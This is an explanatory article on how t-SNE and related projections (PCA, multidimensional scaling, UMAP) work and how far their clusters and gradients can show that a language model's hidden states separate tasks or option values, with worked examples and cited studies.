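# Using t-SNE and related projections to test whether language models separate tasks and option values

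## What does it mean for a language model to separate tasks or option values?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. As it processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which anyone who can run the model on their own hardware can record. Researchers often inspect hidden states by recording one for each of several hundred prompts, reducing each to a point on a flat map, and colouring the points by a property of the prompts. They commonly draw the map with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), a projection method designed to keep each point's near neighbours close. When points of the same colour form patches, researchers often conclude that the model separates the prompts by that property.

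The property may be the task (the kind of problem a prompt sets) or, in a prompt that offers a choice, how much better one option is than another. The two require different evidence, and "separates" has several senses, so a model can separate tasks or option values in one sense but not in another.

### From a prompt to a point

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from other tokens, and a small feedforward network transforms the result. The layer then adds its output to the vector it received. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2026) describes this as making each token's representation richer from layer to layer. A hidden state,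 which many papers call an embedding, is the vector for one token at one layer.

One prompt therefore produces a three-dimensional array of numbers, indexed by layer, token, and vector entry. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per hidden state, a 50-token prompt produces about 6.5 million numbers. A plot can show only one vector per prompt, so the researcher has to choose which vector to use.

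Most studies start with the last token of the prompt. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses a typical procedure. It puts the prompt into the model's chat format, runs the model once without generating an answer, and keeps the final token's vector at every layer. The final token is a sensible choice because attention in these models runs only backwards, so no other token's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt. In *Monkey Jump* (2026), a linear classifier identifying the task from a single hidden state reached 82–90% accuracy at the final token and 47–57% at the token thirty places from the end.

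The alternative is to average the hidden states of all T tokens:

mean state = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

*Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) used averages of this kind for t-SNE plots of three tasks. Averaging seems to help more with tokens the model generated than with tokens in the prompt. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave a model image captions and checked whether captions of similar images received similar vectors. Averaging over the model's generated text worked better than using any single token from it, but averaging over the prompt did no better than using the best single tokens near its end. Averaging also calls for caution when a prompt offers a choice. If the prompt describes a gamble first and a sure payment second, the hidden states of the gamble's tokens cannot contain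 a comparison of the two, because the model computes them without access to the later text. Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes the later states with these earlier ones.

The choice of layer matters as much. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the vectors from every layer of several models on 32 text-processing tasks. They found that some intermediate layer beat the final one in nearly every task, with average gains between 2% and 16%. Quantities show a similar pattern. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), a linear probe (here a linear regression trained on hidden states) estimated the number of tokens a model still had to write. The error was high in the early layers, fell through the middle of the network and levelled off in the upper third.

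How prompts group can also depend on the layer. Shao and colleagues compared hidden states for the same question in two languages and for different questions in one language. Towards the middle layers, translations of the same question became more similar and different questions became less similar, but both trends reversed near the output. A researcher might therefore report that the model groups prompts by language after plotting only the last layer, or by content after plotting only a middle one.

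### Tasks and value differences

A prompt might offer a 50% chance of 100 (and otherwise nothing) or a sure 40. The task is to choose between a gamble and a certain payment. An option's value is how good it is on some stated measure. The simplest measure for gambles is expected value, which is the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 and the sure payment is worth 40, so the value difference, gamble minus sure payment, is 10. Subtracting in the other order gives −10, so a study has to use the same order throughout.

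Expected value is only one way to measure what an option is worth. A person who prefers the sure 40 has made no arithmetic mistake and may dislike risk. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) uses the difference in expected value as a simple baseline for predicting people's choices, and established psychological models predict them better. For moves in a maze, a natural measure is the remaining distance to the exit.

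If the sure payment rises from 40 to 45, 50 and then 60, the value difference falls from 10 to 5, 0 and −10, while the task stays the same. Task is a category, since a prompt asks for a translation or poses a gamble, with no scale between the two. If hidden states reflect the task, we would expect to see clusters. Value difference is a quantity, so if hidden states reflect it, we would expect a gradient, with colour changing gradually in some direction and no gaps. Keeping only the sign of the difference would turn it into two categories, but then differences of 1 and 100 would share a colour, while −1 and 1, which come from almost identical prompts, would get different ones.

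### Why choices alone do not settle the matter

Another, perhaps simpler, test is to look at which option the model picks. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports many choices between a gamble and a sure payment. GPT-5.2 took the gamble in 99.2% of trials where the gamble had the higher expected value and in 2.6% where it had the lower. For the older GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 82.9% and 53.6%. GPT-4o-mini gambled 56.6% of the time when the two options were equal, so making the gamble worse than the sure payment barely changed its behaviour.

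That last result has at least two explanations. Perhaps nothing in the model's hidden states reflected that the sure payment was better, or perhaps the hidden states did reflect this but the choice did not depend on it. The behaviour would be the same either way, and outside researchers cannot examine the hidden states to find out which is right because OpenAI has not released GPT-4o-mini's weights.

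In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model navigate small text mazes. They distinguish three sources of a bad move: the model represents its situation wrongly, it favours the wrong outcome, or it has the right information but that information doesn't determine its move. In three cases they describe, the model chose a direction blocked by a wall, even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the wall blocked that direction.

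In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's choices fail to match the values that can be read from its hidden states. They trained linear probes to read the value of each possible move from the hidden state at the final prompt token, for three models navigating a five-by-five grid. Depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one in 34.2% to 58.3% of situations. The model chose the best move while the probe missed it in at most 1.8%. If bad choices usually happen because a model doesn't use the values it represents, teaching it to calculate values better would help little. However, the probe was trained on the right answers, so its success shows that the hidden state contained the information but doesn't show that the model had worked out what to do.

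### Four senses of "separate"

The claim that a model separates two kinds of prompt may mean that the prompts' hidden states form clusters, that neighbouring hidden states share a label, that a linear classifier can predict the label from the hidden states, or that the model uses the distinction when it answers.

Clusters are compact groups with space between them. A standard measure is the silhouette score, which Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, credit to Peter Rousseeuw's work of 1987. For one point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

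s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score runs from −1 to 1. It is near 1 when the point is much closer to its own group than to any other, near 0 when the point is on the border between two groups, and negative when the point is closer to another group than to its own. A point alone in its group gets 0 by convention, and the score of a whole grouping is the average over all points.

Suppose each hidden state is a single number, with three translation prompts at 0, 1 and 3 and two gambles at 7 and 9. For the translation prompt at 1, the average distance to the other translation prompts is a = (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5 and the average distance to the gambles is b = (6 + 8) / 2 = 7, so s = (7 - 1.5) / 7, or about 0.79. A study should state whether it computed the score on the original hidden states or on the coordinates of the finished plot, because the two results may disagree.

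The neighbour sense of separation is weaker. It depends on how many of the few hidden states closest to each prompt's own have the same label. This count can be high even without compact clusters. For example, if the points form two concentric rings, almost every point has neighbours from its own ring, yet a point's average distance to its own ring may exceed its average distance to the other. t-SNE works by preserving neighbourhoods, so a t-SNE plot is more direct evidence about this claim than about the other three.

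In the linear sense, a model separates tasks or option values if a weighted sum of the numbers in its hidden state gives the answer. For a category, the answer depends on whether the sum is above or below a threshold, while for a quantity, the sum is the estimate. This can succeed even when the clusters are poor. For example, if ten choices have value differences of −45, −35 and so on up to 45, and the hidden state is again one number equal to the value difference, a cut at zero sorts all ten correctly by which option is better. But the choice at 5 has an average distance of 25 to the others on its side of the cut (a) and 30 to those on the other side (b), so its silhouette score is only 0.17. Its two nearest neighbours, at −5 and 15, are on opposite sides of the cut.

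Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so a two-dimensional projection can hide a boundary that exists in the full space. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) generated 200 rewordings of instructions such as "state its antonym" and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each. When they projected these states into two dimensions with linear discriminant analysis (not t-SNE), the tasks formed clear clusters that no straight line could divide. Yet a linear probe on the full vectors identified the task with over 98% accuracy. Distinct groups in a projection also call for some caution. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) includes a PCA plot of which parts of a model each prompt activates. The plot shows distinct groups for code, mathematics, stories and facts, but the paper notes that it "does not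 itself prove separability" and relies on a classifier for that evidence.

No arrangement of points can show that a model uses a separation, because use is a claim about cause. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a direction in a model's hidden states that tracked whether earlier gambling gains or losses were final or still only on paper. Across matched pairs of prompts, however, the size of the shift along that direction had almost no correlation with the change in the model's wager (0.07) or in its appetite for risk (0.001). To test use directly, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

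### Where the plots came from

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, proposed the method for data of many kinds, and images of handwritten digits were among their test cases. Older linear methods such as PCA (principal component analysis), they argued, concentrate on keeping dissimilar points far apart, when for much complicated data it matters more to keep very similar points together.

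Researchers first used t-SNE to study value in networks that play video games. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) presented a network that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. The researchers recorded its last hidden layer during Space Invaders, projected the states with t-SNE and coloured each point by the future reward the network predicted. Another map combined two hours of the network's play with thirty minutes of a human's, and the two sets of points overlapped. *Learning low-dimensional state embeddings and metastable clusters from time series data* (Sun, Gong and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar method to 47,936 states from Demon Attack, each with 512 numbers, and found that neighbouring points tended to have similar predicted values.

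The game networks' results may not carry over to language models. Those networks were trained to predict value, and their last hidden layer fed directly into the value output, so value had to be readable from that layer. The colours also came from the network's own predictions, and they showed how promising a whole situation was, not how much better one move was than another. A language model outputs probabilities for the next token. That format doesn't require a value for each option or the difference between two values, and the researcher who colours the points has to calculate that difference separately.

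## How does t-SNE turn hidden states into a plot?

t-SNE works from the hidden states alone. The researcher's labels, whether tasks or value differences, determine the colours and have no influence on where the points go. The method first converts the distances between hidden states into affinities, which are large for near neighbours and close to zero for everything else. It then puts one point per prompt on a plane, computes affinities between those points as well, and moves the points until the two sets of affinities match as closely as it can make them.

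### Affinities between hidden states

Let xᵢ be the hidden state for prompt i, and let ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² be its squared distance from the hidden state for prompt j. The affinity of i for j is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where k runs over every prompt except i. The numerator is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on xᵢ. Dividing by the sum makes the affinities of each prompt add up to 1, so van der Maaten and Hinton describe p(j|i) as the probability that i would pick j as its neighbour. The bandwidth σᵢ sets the width of the curve, and each prompt has its own.

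The researcher doesn't choose the bandwidths directly. They choose one perplexity for the whole dataset, and the algorithm searches for the bandwidth that gives each point that perplexity. The definition is

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

H is the entropy of the point's affinities in bits. If a point spreads its affinity equally over k other points, its perplexity is k, so perplexity measures the effective number of neighbours. The documentation for scikit-learn's *TSNE*, a widely used Python implementation, recommends a perplexity between 5 and 50 and warns that different values can produce significantly different results. The default is 30.

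For example, suppose again that each hidden state is a single number. A point at 0 has three neighbours, at −1, 1 and 3, so the squared distances are 1, 1 and 9. With a bandwidth of 1, the Gaussian values are e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.607 for each near neighbour and e^(−4.5) ≈ 0.011 for the far one. Dividing each value by their sum, 1.224, gives affinities of about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. The entropy is 1.07 bits and the perplexity is about 2.1, close to 2 because the far neighbour has very little weight.

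If the researcher had asked for a perplexity of 2.5, a bandwidth of 1 would be too narrow. A bandwidth of 2 gives a perplexity of 2.77, which is too high, and the midpoint, 1.5, gives 2.49. Halving the interval a few more times would finish the search. The far neighbour's affinity rises from 0.009 at a bandwidth of 1 to 0.078 at 1.5, so raising the perplexity gives distant points more weight.

These affinities depend on which point is at the centre. The point at 3 is an outlier, with its neighbours 2, 3 and 4 units away. To reach the same perplexity of 2.1, it needs a bandwidth of about 1.5, and its affinity for the point at 0 is then 0.24, compared with 0.009 in the other direction. t-SNE combines the two:

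pᵢⱼ = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n

Here n is the number of points, and dividing by 2n makes the affinities of all pairs sum to 1. In the example, n is 4 and the combined affinity is about 0.031. Combining the affinities lets outliers influence the fit. With a single bandwidth for all points, an outlier would have a tiny affinity with every other point, so its position on the plot would barely affect the fit.

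### Affinities on the plot and the crowding problem

On the plane, prompt i has a point yᵢ, and the affinity between two points is

qᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / Z, where wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

and Z is the sum of w over all pairs. This formula has no bandwidth. Its curve is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, the "t" in t-SNE, and it falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian.

van der Maaten and Hinton chose this curve to deal with what they call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another, while on a plane only three can. Doubling the radius around a point multiplies the available volume by 1,024 in ten dimensions and by 4 on a plane. A plot that gets the short distances right therefore runs out of room for points at moderate distances and has to put them too far away. t-SNE's predecessor, SNE, used a Gaussian on the plane too.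 Each of these distant points then exerted a weak pull, and together the pulls crushed the points towards the centre and closed the gaps between clusters.

*Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) gives an example with ten well-separated clusters in ten dimensions, every pair equally far apart. PCA drew them with heavy overlap. The researchers then flattened each cluster separately and arranged the results to match the original distances as well as possible. The clusters still overlapped, because they formed a ring with a radius of about 4.4, which has room for only about four clusters of the average diameter, 7.3.

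The t-distribution makes room by stretching moderate distances. In the earlier example, the point at 0 had affinities of 0.495 for its near neighbours, 1 unit away, and 0.009 for its far neighbour, 3 units away, a ratio of about 55 to 1. To reproduce that ratio in a plot with the near neighbours still 1 unit away, SNE's Gaussian would place the far neighbour about 2.2 units away, while the t-distribution would place it about 10.4 units away.

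### Fitting the points

t-SNE measures the mismatch between the two sets of affinities with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

This measure penalises separating close neighbours much more than placing distant points together. Suppose a pair of close neighbours has p = 0.1 and the plot puts them far apart, at q = 0.01. With natural logarithms, that pair adds 0.23 to C. If a distant pair has p = 0.01 and the plot puts them close together, at q = 0.1, the pair's own term is −0.023. The second error still raises C slightly, because the q values must sum to 1 and the excess leaves less for true neighbours.

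The algorithm lowers C by gradient descent, a long series of small moves in the direction that reduces C fastest. For point i, the gradient is

4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

and the point moves the opposite way. Each pair acts like a spring. If p is larger than q, the two points are too far apart for their affinity and the spring pulls them together. If p is smaller, it pushes them apart.

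In the early steps, the algorithm multiplies every p by a constant, which is called early exaggeration. Van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied by 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps, and modern implementations usually multiply by 12 for the first 250. The q values still sum to 1, so they can't match the inflated p values, and the algorithm concentrates on fitting the largest p values. This makes clusters tight and leaves empty space between them, so they can move past one another into a better arrangement.

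The result also depends on where the points start. C has many local minima (arrangements that no small move can improve), and the original method started from a random scatter near the centre. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that the quality of their plots varied little between runs, and they saw little harm in running the method several times and keeping the best plot. That seems fine for exploring data, at least if the best plot is the one with the lowest C. But if a researcher is testing whether a model separates tasks, keeping the plot whose colours separate most cleanly biases the test towards finding separation.

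In *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, Kobak and Berens (2019) recommend starting from a PCA layout and using a high learning rate (the size of each step), because naive use of t-SNE often misrepresents the large-scale structure of the data. By default, scikit-learn now starts from PCA and sets the learning rate to the number of points divided by 48, or to 50 if that is larger. The rate is therefore 50 for a study with a few hundred prompts.

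### Why axes, gaps and cluster sizes have no direct meaning

Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, rewrite the objective in a form that makes its blind spots easier to see. Leaving out a constant that doesn't depend on the plot, it is

C = −Σ pᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ + log Σ wᵢⱼ

The first term pulls neighbours together and the second pushes all points apart.

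Both terms depend only on distances between points on the plot. Rotating, flipping or shifting the plot leaves C unchanged, so the horizontal and vertical axes have no meaning of their own. If the choices with the largest value differences end up together on the right, their closeness may be meaningful, but the side they landed on is arbitrary.

The gaps between clusters are almost as arbitrary. The original distances enter the objective only through p. For a point with a bandwidth of 1, a cluster 10 units away has a Gaussian value of e^(−50), and one 100 units away has a value of e^(−5000). Both are effectively zero. Modern implementations set p to exactly zero outside each point's nearest neighbours, usually three times as many as the perplexity. Moving a cluster from 10 to 100 units away therefore has almost no effect on the first term, and the second term contains no original distances.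 When Coda and colleagues plotted their ten equidistant clusters with t-SNE, some clusters formed a ring around others. Starting from PCA may preserve some of the broad arrangement, but nothing in C enforces it.

This argument requires the number of points in each cluster to be well above the perplexity. With 20 prompts per task and a perplexity of 30, t-SNE has to widen the bandwidths until they include prompts from other tasks, so the distances between tasks affect the affinities.

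The bandwidth search removes information about cluster size and density. If every distance in the worked example were ten times larger, the search would give a bandwidth of 10 instead of 1, and the affinities would be the same. A tight cluster and a loose one can therefore come out the same size. *χ-SOM*, a paper on mapping large collections of chemicals, tested this on synthetic data with two clusters of different density. The t-SNE plot did not show the difference at any settings the researchers tried, including the defaults. Adding the same constant to every squared distance also leaves the affinities unchanged. Bergam and colleagues use this property to prove how badly a plot can misrepresent the separation between clusters.

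t-SNE's settings can change the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them even when the data stay the same. Böhm and colleagues plotted 70,000 images of handwritten digits to test the effect of keeping exaggeration on for the whole run instead of just the start. When it was on only at the start, the ten digits formed clusters with little white space between them. When it stayed on at a factor of 4, the clusters shrank and the white space grew. At a factor of 30, all the clusters joined up.

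A t-SNE plot can keep similar data points close together. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a variant of t-SNE to plot 6,000 digit images, then guessed each digit from its nearest neighbour. The guesses were wrong 5.13% of the time using the two-dimensional plot and 5.75% of the time using the original 784 pixels, so in this case the projection did not make nearest-neighbour guesses less accurate.

### PCA, multidimensional scaling and UMAP

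The other common projections make different trade-offs.

| Method | What it mainly preserves | Linear? | Can the layout vary between runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Variance, and so large distances | Yes | No, apart from flipped axes |
| Classical multidimensional scaling | Pairwise distances | Yes, with straight-line distances | No, apart from flipped or rotated axes |
| Stress-based multidimensional scaling | Pairwise distances | No | Yes, with the starting layout |
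| t-SNE | Near neighbours | No | Yes, with the starting layout |
| UMAP | Near neighbours | No | Yes, through random sampling |

In a PCA plot, each coordinate is a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state. The first axis is the direction along which the hidden states vary most, and the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first. Each axis therefore has a definite meaning, and a researcher can place a new prompt on an existing plot by applying the same weights. Standard t-SNE has no formula for placing new points. However, the two PCA axes may capture only a small part of the variation, and clusters that differ only in other directions overlap in the plot.

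Multidimensional scaling starts from a table of distances. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* describes the aim as keeping the closest points closest and the furthest points furthest. The classical version gives the same layout as PCA when the distances are ordinary straight-line ones. Other versions minimise a quantity called stress, for example

stress = Σ (δᵢⱼ − ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖)²

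where δᵢⱼ is the original distance. A cluster 100 units away and one 10 units away make very different demands here, whereas in t-SNE they can be indistinguishable. But an error of 2 units counts the same for a pair of near neighbours as for a pair at opposite ends of the data, so the method can scramble neighbourhoods to get the long distances right.

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection; McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) is the main alternative to t-SNE. It links each point to its k nearest neighbours, with weights that fall as distance grows, and adjusts the scale at each point so that the weights sum to log₂ k. It then lays out this network by pulling linked points together and pushing others apart. To save time, it pushes each point away from only a few randomly chosen others at each step, which is one reason the plot differs from run to run. Another setting controls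 how tightly points can pack together. McInnes and colleagues call this setting essentially aesthetic, so how compact a UMAP cluster looks is partly a display choice.

UMAP's axes have no specific meaning either. McInnes and colleagues argue that UMAP captures more large-scale structure than t-SNE. They also warn that it can find patterns in noise when the sample is small, and that its approximations can give poor layouts with fewer than 500 points. Many studies of prompts have about that many points.

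Böhm and colleagues found that t-SNE and UMAP are more alike than their descriptions suggest. UMAP's random sampling greatly weakens the repulsion between points, and its plot of the digits resembled a t-SNE plot with an exaggeration factor of about 4. They also found that stronger attraction represents continuous structure better, while stronger repulsion represents separate clusters better and keeps more of the true neighbours. Ordinary t-SNE is therefore better suited to showing tasks as separate groups than to showing a value difference as a continuous gradient, so a researcher who expects a gradient has reason to try more exaggeration as well.

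### A fully reported example

In *Spatial Induction Heads*, Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) report their t-SNE settings in enough detail for others to repeat the procedure. They studied small two-layer transformers with the same basic architecture as language models, but trained on cellular automata instead of text. In the simplest version, an automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a rule sets each cell's next value from the current values of that cell and its two neighbors. The model sees several rows and has to predict the next ones without being told the rule.

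Three cells with two possible values each give eight neighbourhoods. For the main plot, the researchers ran the model on 6,000 sequences generated by rules it hadn't seen in training and recorded hidden states at five stages of the network. At each stage they kept 800 hidden states per neighbourhood, or 6,400 in total. Half of each 800 came from cases where the next value was 0 and half from cases where it was 1, so groups that match the neighbourhoods can't simply reflect differences in the mix of next values.

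Each hidden state had 128 entries. The researchers reduced these to 50 with PCA, a step that scikit-learn's documentation also recommends because it removes some noise and speeds up the distance calculations. (Anything that varies only along the discarded directions can't appear in the plot.) They then ran t-SNE with these settings:

- perplexity 30 and ordinary straight-line distance
- a PCA starting layout and a random seed of 42
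- early exaggeration of 12, an automatic learning rate and 1,000 steps
- the Barnes–Hut approximation, which speeds up the calculation by treating distant groups of points as single points.

With 6,400 points, the automatic rule gives a learning rate of about 133. The researchers drew the points in random order so that one colour wouldn't systematically cover another.

The researchers coloured the same layouts twice, once by neighbourhood and once by the next value. The hidden states clustered by neighbourhood after the first layer's feedforward network, and by next value after the second layer's attention step. This matches their prediction that the model first gathers the relevant cells and then looks for earlier cases with the same neighbourhood. Because they ran t-SNE separately at each stage, a point's position can't be compared across panels. The fixed seed helps others redraw the plots,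 but it doesn't show how much the layout would change under a different seed or perplexity.

Kazemian and colleagues call these plots qualitative. They caution that the distances and clusters in a plot may not reflect the original hidden states, and that the hidden states can contain information even when the plot has no clear clusters. They rely on linear probes for quantitative evidence about what the hidden states contain at each stage.

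## How far can the clusters in a t-SNE plot be trusted?

When hidden states form tight, well-separated groups, t-SNE usually draws them as groups, and mathematicians have proved that it does so for some kinds of data. Researchers usually want to infer groups in the hidden states from groups on the plot, which is a much weaker inference because t-SNE can draw the same clear clusters from data in which the groups barely differ. Most experiments on this question used synthetic data, images or cell measurements, but the main proofs cover any set of vectors, including hidden states.

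### When clustered data give a clustered plot

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, studied early exaggeration, the opening phase in which the algorithm inflates the affinities. They count data as clustered if any two points in the same group have at least a minimum affinity. For a group of m points in a dataset of n, the condition is

pᵢⱼ ≥ 1 / (10nm)

The minimum affinity between two points in the same group is about a tenth of what it would be if every point spread its affinity evenly over its own group. If every such pair meets this minimum and the settings are suitable, each group's diameter on the plot shrinks exponentially until it reaches a limit. The limit is smaller when the group's members have less affinity for points outside it.

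The proof does not rule out two groups shrinking onto the same spot, although Linderman and Steinerberger argue that a random start makes this extremely unlikely. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) addressed this in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* by also tracking the centre of each group. They require the groups to be roughly spherical, which they define using a number b for each group and a tolerance γ. The squared distance between any two members of a group must be at least b / (1 + γ), and each member must have at least 51% of its group within a squared distance of b. The squared distance between points in different groups must be at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of their two b values, where n is the total number of points. Each group must also be at least a tenth of the average group size. Under these conditions, t-SNE with early exaggeration will, with high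 probability, make every group visible, meaning that each point is at least twice as far from outsiders as from members of its own group.

The guarantee can hold even when the clusters are only weakly separated. For round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, the centres must be about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while each cloud has a radius of about d^(1/2). In 4,096 dimensions, the centres would be about 8 apart and each cloud would have a radius of about 64. Two such clouds would have a silhouette score of only about 0.004, so a clear plot can come from clusters that barely separate in the original space.

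Real data rarely meet either set of conditions. In *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) checked them on several datasets with known clusters. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, 48% of same-cluster pairs had affinities below the minimum that Linderman and Steinerberger require. The images that Linderman and Steinerberger used as their real-life example also failed to meet their conditions. None of the datasets that Yang and colleagues checked against Arora and colleagues' separation condition met it at any value of γ they tried. One cause is that points at opposite ends of a long or curved cluster have almost no affinity for each other.

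t-SNE can still work well on data that break these conditions, as it often does with handwritten digits. The proofs help to explain why the method succeeds, but they don't certify most of the plots that researchers publish. Arora and colleagues' theorem also describes the layout at the end of early exaggeration, and a normal run continues for hundreds of steps after that.

### Why a clustered plot doesn't show how separate the groups are

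Bergam and colleagues base their main results on what happens when every squared distance grows by the same constant C. Each Gaussian value in the affinity formula becomes

exp(−(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + C) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) × exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The factor exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) is the same for every j, so it cancels between the numerator of p(j|i) and the sum in the denominator. The old bandwidth therefore gives the same affinities and perplexity as before, and the bandwidth search selects it again. The rest of the algorithm uses the data only through the affinities, so it produces the same plot from the same starting layout.

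With enough dimensions, any dataset can be changed so that the squared distance between every two points grows by the same constant C. Each point gets its own new coordinate, where its value is √(C/2) and every other point's value is 0. Any two points then differ by √(C/2) in two of the new coordinates, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance.

Suppose a dataset has two groups, with squared distances of 1 within a group and 4 between groups. The ordinary distances are 1 and 2, so every point has a silhouette score of (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives 101 and 104, so the ordinary distances become about 10.05 and 10.20, and the silhouette score falls to 0.15 / 10.20, or about 0.015. With a bandwidth of 1, however, a point's affinity for a member of its own group is still e^1.5, or about 4.5, times its affinity for a member of the other group. A reader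 therefore can't tell from the plot alone which dataset produced it.

Bergam and colleagues prove that every clustered dataset has "impostors" of this kind. For any fraction, there is another dataset that has that fraction of the original's silhouette score and exactly the same possible final layouts at every perplexity. A plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can therefore come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0. They also built an impostor for a real dataset of gene activity in 2,638 cells. The clusters in the impostor data were much less separated than those in the original data, but the two plots were practically indistinguishable.

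The impostors keep the order of each point's neighbours, so a point's nearest neighbour in the original is still its nearest in the impostor. If a researcher claims only that prompts for the same task tend to be neighbours, the impostors don't undermine that claim. But the plot misleads someone who takes the white space between clusters as a measure of how different the model's hidden states are for two tasks.

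Many studies reduce the data with PCA first, which breaks the exact cancellation. But in Bergam and colleagues' tests on two Gaussian clouds, datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar plots after this step. UMAP isn't exactly invariant either. When the researchers ran it on the impostor of the cell data, the clusters moved around, but the plot was otherwise much the same.

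### When all the distances are nearly equal

Adding a large constant makes all distances almost equal in relative terms, and distances in high-dimensional data are often almost equal already. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) plotted 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each turned into a vector of 768 numbers by a language model. Multidimensional scaling produced a blur because the distances were all similar, while t-SNE and UMAP showed many clusters with recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics.

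The sensitivity that lets t-SNE find topics in such data also makes it unstable. Bergam and colleagues prove that any final layout t-SNE can produce can also come from a dataset in which every squared distance is within a tiny margin of 1. Two datasets whose distances differ by less than 1% can therefore have completely different plots, as the researchers demonstrated with 200 points. They chose the small differences deliberately to produce particular pictures. Random noise would be unlikely to produce two clean groups that matched a researcher's task labels, so such a match is still some evidence that the labels are related to the hidden states.

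Li and Mossel (2026) show in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that when all distances are equal, the best layout by t-SNE's objective puts every point in the same place. The same layout is optimal whenever the perplexity is at least n − 1, where n is the number of points, because every point then has equal affinity for all the others. With 31 prompts and a perplexity of 30, the affinities contain no information about the hidden states.

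Li and Mossel also proved a version for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, assuming one fixed bandwidth for all points. In this setting, the best layout packs nearly all the points into a tiny disc. Plotting software normally enlarges the layout to fill the frame, so a reader may not notice the crowding.

This seems to conflict with Arora and colleagues' guarantee, but Li and Mossel's experiments mostly support the reading that both results hold. They considered a sphere with a thin band removed around its equator, which leaves two groups that t-SNE ought to separate. The whole layout is very small, and enlarging it reveals the two groups, but within each group most points sit beside points that were not originally close to them. A plot can therefore get the groups right while the arrangement inside them may be meaningless, which matters to anyone looking for a gradient of value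 differences within one task.

### What a few extra points can do

Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added a single point at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared.

The worked example helps explain why one added point can disrupt a plot. The mean squared distance from a dataset's average to its points is half the mean squared distance between pairs. In the version with squared distances of 101 and 104, a point added at the average would be at a squared distance of about 51 from every other point, closer than any member of the same group. It becomes every point's nearest neighbour by a wide margin and takes a large share of the affinity. To reach the requested perplexity, t-SNE has to widen the bandwidths until the difference between 101 and 104 matters much less. In the version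 with squared distances of 1 and 4, the added point would be at about 1.25, farther away than members of the same group, and should do far less harm. So one new point can affect two datasets very differently even if their original plots are identical. Higher perplexities weaken the effect, and UMAP is less sensitive than t-SNE to a single point, although several can still distort its clusters.

A test on vectors from a language model gave a similar result. RoBERTa, a model from 2019, turned 2,225 BBC news articles into vectors of 1,024 numbers, and the t-SNE plot showed clusters for the five topics: business, entertainment, politics, sport and technology. The researchers then added 220 artificial points, about 10% of the original number. To link different topics, they made each point by averaging the centre of a broad cluster with ten randomly chosen articles. This could halve the plot's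 silhouette score, calculated from the original articles only. Prompts that mix several tasks might have a similar effect, but the experiment used constructed vectors, not real texts that mix topics.

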